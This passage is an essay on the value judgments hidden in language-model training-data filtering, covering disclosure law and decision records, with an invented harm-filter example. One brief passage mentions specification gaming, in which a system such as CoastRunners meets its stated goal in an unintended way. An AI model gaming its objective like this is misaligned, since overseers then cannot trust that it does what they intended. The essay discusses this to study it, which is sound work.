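Governments can make a choice for every company at once and enforce it. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that promotes ethnic hatred or terrorism, but also content that harms the nation's image or encourages the overthrow of the socialist system. Providers must take preventive measures at several stages, including when they select training data. Organisations that do not offer their models to the mainland public are exempt.

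A national standard with more detailed requirements, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. A draft of it, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required providers to assess each source before collecting it and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the information was "illegal and unhealthy". An earlier technical document with the same name as the draft used that phrase mainly for 29 listed types of risk, and required providers to submit safety assessments to the authorities. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains in *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of a draft standard for training data, that "safety" in that draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

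Like a filter's threshold, the 5% limit implies a judgment about how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. If 600 of a forum's 10,000 posts break the rules, the forum exceeds the limit and the provider has to give up the other 9,400 posts too. If providers could only take or leave whole sources, 5% would be the right limit for someone who thinks collecting a forbidden post is 19 times as bad as losing a permitted one. Few developers have put such a judgment into a rule that outsiders can read.

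The rule is clear, but that doesn't make it legitimate. The officials who benefit from removing criticism of the Party also decide what counts as criticism, and citizens cannot replace them in a competitive election. Schroeder's argument doesn't support these values, because it depends on procedures in which citizens' own values help determine the result. An elected government has a better claim to make these choices, but it too has an interest in what people read about it. An election can also put its critics in charge of the same rules, which could happen to either side in the American dispute over "woke" AI. Governments have a stronger case for restricting images of child abuse or stolen medical records. Most people accept laws on such material, the laws protect people outside the government, and in many countries courts can review how officials apply them.

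### Matching choices to people

*No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"* (2022) draws on fifty years of environmental and health policy to argue that one strategy may not fit every situation in which scientists give advice. The same is probably true of training data. A choice deserves a more demanding procedure if it changes the model a lot, if mistakes would affect people who had no part in making it, or if it is hard to undo. A national vote on every choice would be impractical, since even 38,252 votes from a thousand people produced only a list of general principles.

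| Choice | Who should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two pages must be to count as duplicates | Developers, by a shared convention | The choice is technical, and a common setting makes corpora comparable |
| Whether a dialect word is an insult | Raters who speak the dialect | They know how people use the word |
| How bad it is to keep abuse compared with losing acceptable text | A panel of the public, with extra places for the groups most at risk | The mistakes harm people who cannot change the filter |
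| Whether an assistant swears | Users | They can change the setting and mostly affect themselves |
| Whether to exclude images of child abuse | Governments, subject to the courts | Nearly everyone agrees, and every company should follow the same rule |

A choice that looks technical can turn out to belong in a different row. In the example of pages on compulsory voting, removing duplicates cut the opposing side's share from 90% to 64%. A developer can test for this by building small corpora with two or three reasonable settings. Engineers can choose the setting if the balance of opinion or the share of a dialect hardly changes, but they should bring in other people if it changes a lot.

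The panel would need to see the effects of each ratio, such as how much abuse and how much acceptable writing in the dialect it removes. A small company could not afford to run such a panel for each model. Schroeder suggests that scientific societies, which have more resources than individual teams, should find out what the public values on the questions that come up most often. An association of developers could do the same and share the results with all its members. However, an outside body should choose the panel and write the questions, since the companies have a stake in the result.

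If the panel splits almost evenly, a developer could publish a corpus for each side, as Schroeder's allowance for two sets of democratic values suggests. A company that can afford only one model should usually choose the option that is easier to reverse. That means keeping the disputed documents and labelling them, unless they contain dangerous knowledge and the model's weights will be public.

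## Which choices to make explicit and how to record them

Outsiders can question a decision about training data only if someone has recorded the options and the reasons for choosing one. *ETHICS WHITEPAPER* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research on language models, advises developers to document the choices they make when collecting text and their reasons, but warns that this is "much easier said than done".

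Between the crawl and the finished model, a team makes many choices, from the shortest page worth keeping to how often a text may repeat. Justifying every one would take time needed for training and make it hard for readers to find the few that matter. Developers need a way to pick out the choices that deserve a decision record. This is a written account of one choice that gives the options, the errors expected, who bears them, who decided and why.

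### A test based on inductive risk

According to the argument from inductive risk, a choice depends on non-epistemic values when it could go wrong, the mistake would harm someone, and the evidence doesn't determine how much harm to risk. Most of a test follows from this. A choice needs a decision record if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. The team can foresee the errors.
2. The errors are serious or fall unevenly on different people.
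3. The errors are hard to undo later.
4. Reasonable people would weigh the errors differently.

The first condition is needed because nobody can weigh a mistake they had no way of expecting. But a team shouldn't benefit from not looking, so "foresee" has to include whatever a small trial or the published research would have revealed. The second condition excludes filters for leftover layout code, whose mistakes slightly reduce accuracy and hurt nobody in particular. The third excludes settings that users can change, such as whether a model swears, because a choice needs less justification when mistakes can be corrected quickly.

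The fourth condition excludes a filter that removes instructions for poisoning a reservoir. The formula for a filter's threshold makes this condition more exact, because a disagreement about values matters here only if it would change the data. In the invented corpus of a million documents, a developer should remove the same 100,000 documents whether keeping a harmful one is 3 times or 40 times as bad as losing an acceptable one, so people who disagree that much can still share a filter. But the right decision about 80,000 documents changes at a ratio of 2.3, so people with ratios of 2 and 3 would treat those documents differently even though their values hardly differ.

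Requiring all four conditions keeps the number of records small, but it lets a serious and irreversible choice go unrecorded if the team believes everyone agrees with it. Teams whose members have similar backgrounds are poor judges of that. A developer should therefore list every filter in a line or two, including those without a record, so that outsiders can object that a choice was more contested than the team thought.

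### Six choices

For most of the main choices about data, some parts meet the four conditions and others don't.

| Choice | Part that needs a record | Part that usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whether to use text whose owners refuse permission | Which of two nearly identical crawls to use |
| Languages | Which languages to leave out | The cutoff for counting a page as English, if few real pages depend on it |
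| Quality filter | The examples that define quality | The rule for removing layout code |
| Harm filter | What counts as harmful, and the threshold | The removal of text that nearly everyone wants gone |
| Mixture weights | The tests used to choose the weights | The exact weight of each topic |
| Rater instructions | The meaning of words such as "toxic" and "helpful" | Rules about spelling and layout |

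If a team honours site owners' refusals, it can foresee that owners will keep control of their work and users will get a model trained on less text. Honouring and ignoring refusals are both hard to reverse, because a developer can't easily remove text from a trained model, and a page the crawler skipped may have disappeared by the time anyone wants it. People who care most about consent will also weigh these losses differently from people who care most about access to knowledge.

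Leaving out a language harms its speakers, and adding it later means more training. The BLOOM volunteers left out German and Russian, and outsiders could have learned from a decision record whether this reflected a judgment about need or just who happened to take part. The cutoff for English matters less. A team unsure whether to record it can read a few hundred pages that CuraWeb's cutoff would keep and FineWeb's would remove. If most of them are mislabelled, a shared convention is enough. If many are by bilingual writers, like whoever wrote the post on compulsory voting, the errors affect some writers more than others and the cutoff needs a record too.

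The errors of quality filters are now foreseeable. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind, one of whom described how quality filters remove African American and Hispanic vernacular. The record should focus on the examples of quality used to train the filter. A score alone means little to readers, but they can judge whether answers from a Reddit forum are a sensible standard of good writing.

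Similarly, a record of mixture weights should focus on the tests used to choose them, because the value judgment lies in which tasks count and how much. The Olmo 3 team accepted worse results on some tasks in return for a better average, and someone who depends on those tasks might have chosen differently.

Instructions to raters are easier to change than a corpus, because a company can rewrite them and pay for new ratings. Any instructions that define contested words still need a record, since a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. The record should also describe the raters, but Zhao and colleagues report that the firms supplying raters may refuse to disclose who the raters are or where they live. In that case, the record should state what is missing and why. Similarly, a developer who builds on a corpus someone else filtered may only be able to write that nobody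 on the team reviewed the filter.

### What existing documents cover

Several kinds of document already exist for describing data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the makers of a dataset answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results.

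Some of these questions touch on value judgments. If a sample isn't representative, its makers should explain why, and they should mention anything about the cleaning that might lead to unfair treatment of a group. But for filtering itself, Gebru and colleagues ask only what the makers did and whether the raw data and the software are available. A team could truthfully answer that it removed 100,000 documents that a classifier had scored above 0.1, without disclosing that 58,000 of them were acceptable or why it accepted losing them. A separate question covers errors in the finished dataset, but not good documents that a filter removed.

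Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, pay more attention to people. A data statement describes the varieties of language in a dataset and the backgrounds of the speakers and annotators. It also includes a "curation rationale", which explains which texts the makers chose and what they were trying to achieve. A good data statement would show that a corpus contained very little of a dialect, though not necessarily that a filter had removed most of it.

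Google's first data card was a shorter version of a datasheet. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) proposes a fuller kind that explains the reasons behind a dataset as well as the facts. This format comes closest to a decision record. But a rationale such as "to make the model safer" explains why a team has a filter without explaining why it accepted one error rate rather than another.

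Developers also tend to leave out the most relevant parts of a dataset's documentation. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public dataset repositories, found that documentation was most complete on a dataset's uses and motivation and least complete on collection and processing, where it often had no information.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models, including large language models, must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name the large public datasets they used, describe the languages in their data, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text scraped, though small companies can list fewer. Providers report the amount of text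 by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two corpora in it can differ in size by a factor of thousands.

The template mainly serves people with legal rights to protect, such as copyright holders. The Commission deliberately kept the exact mix of sources and "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential. A section on removing illegal content leaves out "data selection practices", such as choosing text to make a model more capable. The closest the template comes to covering the choice of a filter is requiring providers who used only part of a large public dataset to describe their general approach to selecting that part.

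Annex XI of the Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. This documentation is more detailed than what they must publish, and covers the main design choices, the reasons for them, and how the provider filtered the data. An official could use it to ask about a threshold, but the annex does not mention error rates and the public cannot read the answers.

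Article 10 of the Act concerns data for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, so it does not directly cover a corpus for a general assistant. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must act on what they find. They must also identify the assumptions behind the data and any gaps in it. The data should be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but this is little help when a change, such as a stricter filter threshold, reduces one kind of error and increases another.

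The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For systems like the job-applicant program, the new start date would be December 2027 at the latest. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the rules that took effect in August 2026 concerned general-purpose models, transparency and prohibited practices.

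Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. They must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose. This requirement is more direct than anything in the European template, but a developer can meet it by stating a general aim. Neither AB 2013 nor OMB's rules for federal purchases require a count of mistakes.

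### How fully companies comply

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search for the summaries of training content that European law requires. The search found four, from Hugging Face, the Apertus team, the SpeakLeash project and Bria AI, and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, but several of these companies had released newer models.

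The search took place before anyone could enforce the rule, so more companies may have published summaries since. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler.

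Blankvoort and colleagues graded each summary on up to 242 points. Apertus did best, with an A for transparency, an A+ for usefulness and full marks for its section on data processing. These grades measure how well a provider answers the Commission's questions, and the Commission doesn't ask why a provider chose a particular filter setting. A team could therefore earn the same grades without explaining why 5% was the right share of toxic text to remove in each language.

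*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall is probably due to a harder test, since only nine of the indicators stayed the same and some of the others became stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Companies were especially secretive about data. They earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired it, and 15% for disclosing its size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders. Eight of the 13 earned nothing in the second category.

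The index has three indicators on data processing, which cover the methods, the purpose of each method and how the developer implements it. IBM met all three and scored 95 overall. But a company could score 100 without publishing how many good documents its filters removed, or why it considered that number acceptable.

### A decision record for the invented filter

A decision record for a harm filter can fit on a page. The example below uses the invented corpus, in which 50,000 of the million documents are in a regional dialect. The panel and its votes are invented too. It compared four options:

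| Option | Acceptable documents lost | Of these, in the dialect | Harmful documents kept | Total cost by the panel's ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Remove nothing | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 540,000 |
| B. Remove the 20,000 highest-scoring documents | 2,000 | 0 | 42,000 | 380,000 |
| C. Remove the 100,000 highest-scoring documents | 58,000 | 21,000 | 18,000 | 304,000 |
| D. As C, but keep the 30,000 that are in the dialect | 37,000 | 0 | 27,000 | 280,000 |

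The rest of the record explains the choice:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Choice | Which documents to remove as harmful before pretraining |
| Meaning of "harmful" | Contains insults, threats or incitement against people. Speakers of the dialect rated the examples in the dialect |
| Decision | Option D, with scores attached to the 30,000 dialect documents |
| Cost ratios | Losing an acceptable document counts as 1, or 5 if it is in the dialect. Keeping a harmful document counts as 9 |
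| Reasons | Speakers of the dialect will use the model, and text in the dialect is hard to replace |
| Who bears the errors | Writers of the 37,000 acceptable documents lost, and users interested in their subjects. People whom abuse targets, including speakers of the dialect, because all 9,400 harmful documents in the dialect stay |
| Uncertainty | About 30% of the 30,000 dialect documents are harmful, but the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 40% |
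| Decided by | A panel of 24 members of the public, chosen by an outside body, with six speakers of the dialect and six people from groups that abuse often targets. December 2026 |
| Dissent | Nine members. Six preferred C, because D keeps 9,000 more harmful documents. Three preferred B, because historians and moderators need a model that knows such text |
| Review | December 2027, or sooner if a check finds that more than 36% of the 30,000 documents are harmful |

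Readers can use the counts without sharing the panel's values. Someone who agrees with the panel but gives the dialect no extra weight can calculate that the weighted total of mistakes is 220,000 for C and still 280,000 for D, and would therefore prefer C. Someone who considers every mistake equally bad would prefer B.

The 36% threshold follows from giving a weight of 5 to removing a harmless document and 9 to keeping a harmful one. Removing a dialect document is then right if its probability of being harmful exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36. The uncertainty entry therefore reveals a weakness in the decision, because option D is wrong by the panel's own values if the true share of harmful documents is 40%. Reading a random sample of 1,000 of these documents would usually estimate the share to within about three percentage points, so the team should do that before training rather than wait a year.

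The cost ratios belong next to the error counts, not on a separate page about ethics. Gebru and colleagues found that product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers removed the section and spread such questions among those about collection and processing.

### Values that nobody noticed

Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, doubts that disclosure can do as much as its supporters hope. He distinguishes retrospective transparency, which concerns value judgments that developers have already made, from prospective transparency, which tells people about such judgments in time to influence them. He argues that retrospective transparency works well for values that enter through the way developers formulate a problem, but not for those that enter through inductive risk. A third source of values is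 specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated goal in a way its makers didn't intend, as the CoastRunners program did. He sees this as a serious problem even for prospective transparency.

His point about inductive risk is a good reason not to rely on a record published after training. By then, a reader who disagrees with the ratio of 9 can no longer change the model. Developers should therefore circulate a draft while the choice is still open, as the invented panel's procedure would allow. Even a draft is incomplete, because a filter's effects on a model depend on all the other filters and can't be inferred from document counts.

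Specification gaming is a harder problem for decision records. Suppose the abuse filter has learned to remove messages about football instead. The team would record in good faith that it removes abuse, and no account of the team's values would reveal the mistake. Reading a sample of the removed documents might, but people usually find only the patterns they think to look for. A decision record can cover the errors a team foresees, but the others have to be found through later tests of the model.

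### Openness that lowers trust

Stephen John's *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) warns that openness about how scientists really work may reduce trust in results that deserve it, because many people have a false picture of good science and the reality doesn't match it. One of his examples is the 2009 leak of climate researchers' emails, which showed a good deal of ordinary scientific practice that looked improper to outsiders.

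The same problem could well arise with training data. Suppose an employers' association believes that honest data is neutral. It reads that a panel counted one group's documents five times and knowingly kept 27,000 harmful documents, and concludes that the developer rigged the corpus. It still trusts a competitor that has a worse filter and publishes nothing, which is unfair to the more careful developer.

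But John's argument is about justified trust. Scientists can appeal to peer review, rival laboratories and a long record of correcting mistakes, while a chatbot user usually has no comparable reason to trust a company's unpublished filter. If outsiders can't tell whether a developer deserves trust, secrecy protects careless developers as well as careful ones. A leak or a lawsuit is also likely to expose the false picture eventually, and people will then have better grounds for suspicion. Requiring records from every developer would at least remove the advantage of staying silent. The association's members don't all need to read the records, since the association can employ someone who knows that every filter makes mistakes.

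### Trade secrets

Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet could reveal proprietary information or expose its makers to legal risk, and Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

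A record for a harm filter reveals little of commercial value. A competitor who learns that a panel set the ratio at 9 still lacks the documents, the classifier and the computers. IBM's score in the transparency index is evidence that a company can disclose far more than this and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand such information more than users of a free chatbot do.

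The objection is stronger for quality filters and mixture weights, where knowing which examples and tests worked best could save a rival months of experiments. Publishing the exact threshold of a spam filter would also help spammers. In these cases, a developer could give the full record to a regulator or independent auditor and publish a version with the error counts, the groups affected and the dissent. The public version is necessary because private disclosure cannot by itself create public trust, as the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues.

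Recording these choices can create legal risk. If a company writes "we kept 27,000 harmful documents," anyone who later sues it can use that statement as evidence. A company that never counted the documents creates no such evidence, so few lawyers would advise recording the number unless the law required it or protected companies that kept honest records.

### Documents written for show

A requirement to keep records can also produce uninformative ones. Blankvoort and colleagues describe how Microsoft, in its document, answered the question of whether it had used public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Companies could fill in decision records the same way, writing "balanced approach" instead of giving the ratio and "stakeholders" instead of naming the people affected.

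Numbers are harder to fake than such phrases, as long as someone can check them. An auditor with access to the removed documents can draw 1,000 at random and have people read them. If, according to the record, 37,000 of the 70,000 removed documents were acceptable, about 530 of the sample should be too. If the readers count 700 instead, either the record is wrong or they understand "harmful" differently, and the company would have to explain which.

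It is harder to catch a company whose engineers choose a threshold because it saves money, then look for a cost ratio that justifies it. Dated drafts and comparisons between records make this more difficult to do. If a company treats keeping a harmful document as nine times as bad as losing an acceptable one in its English corpus, but only twice as bad in its Spanish corpus, Spanish speakers can ask why. The company may have a good reason, such as a shortage of Spanish text. If it doesn't, it probably picked the ratios to justify thresholds it had already chosen.
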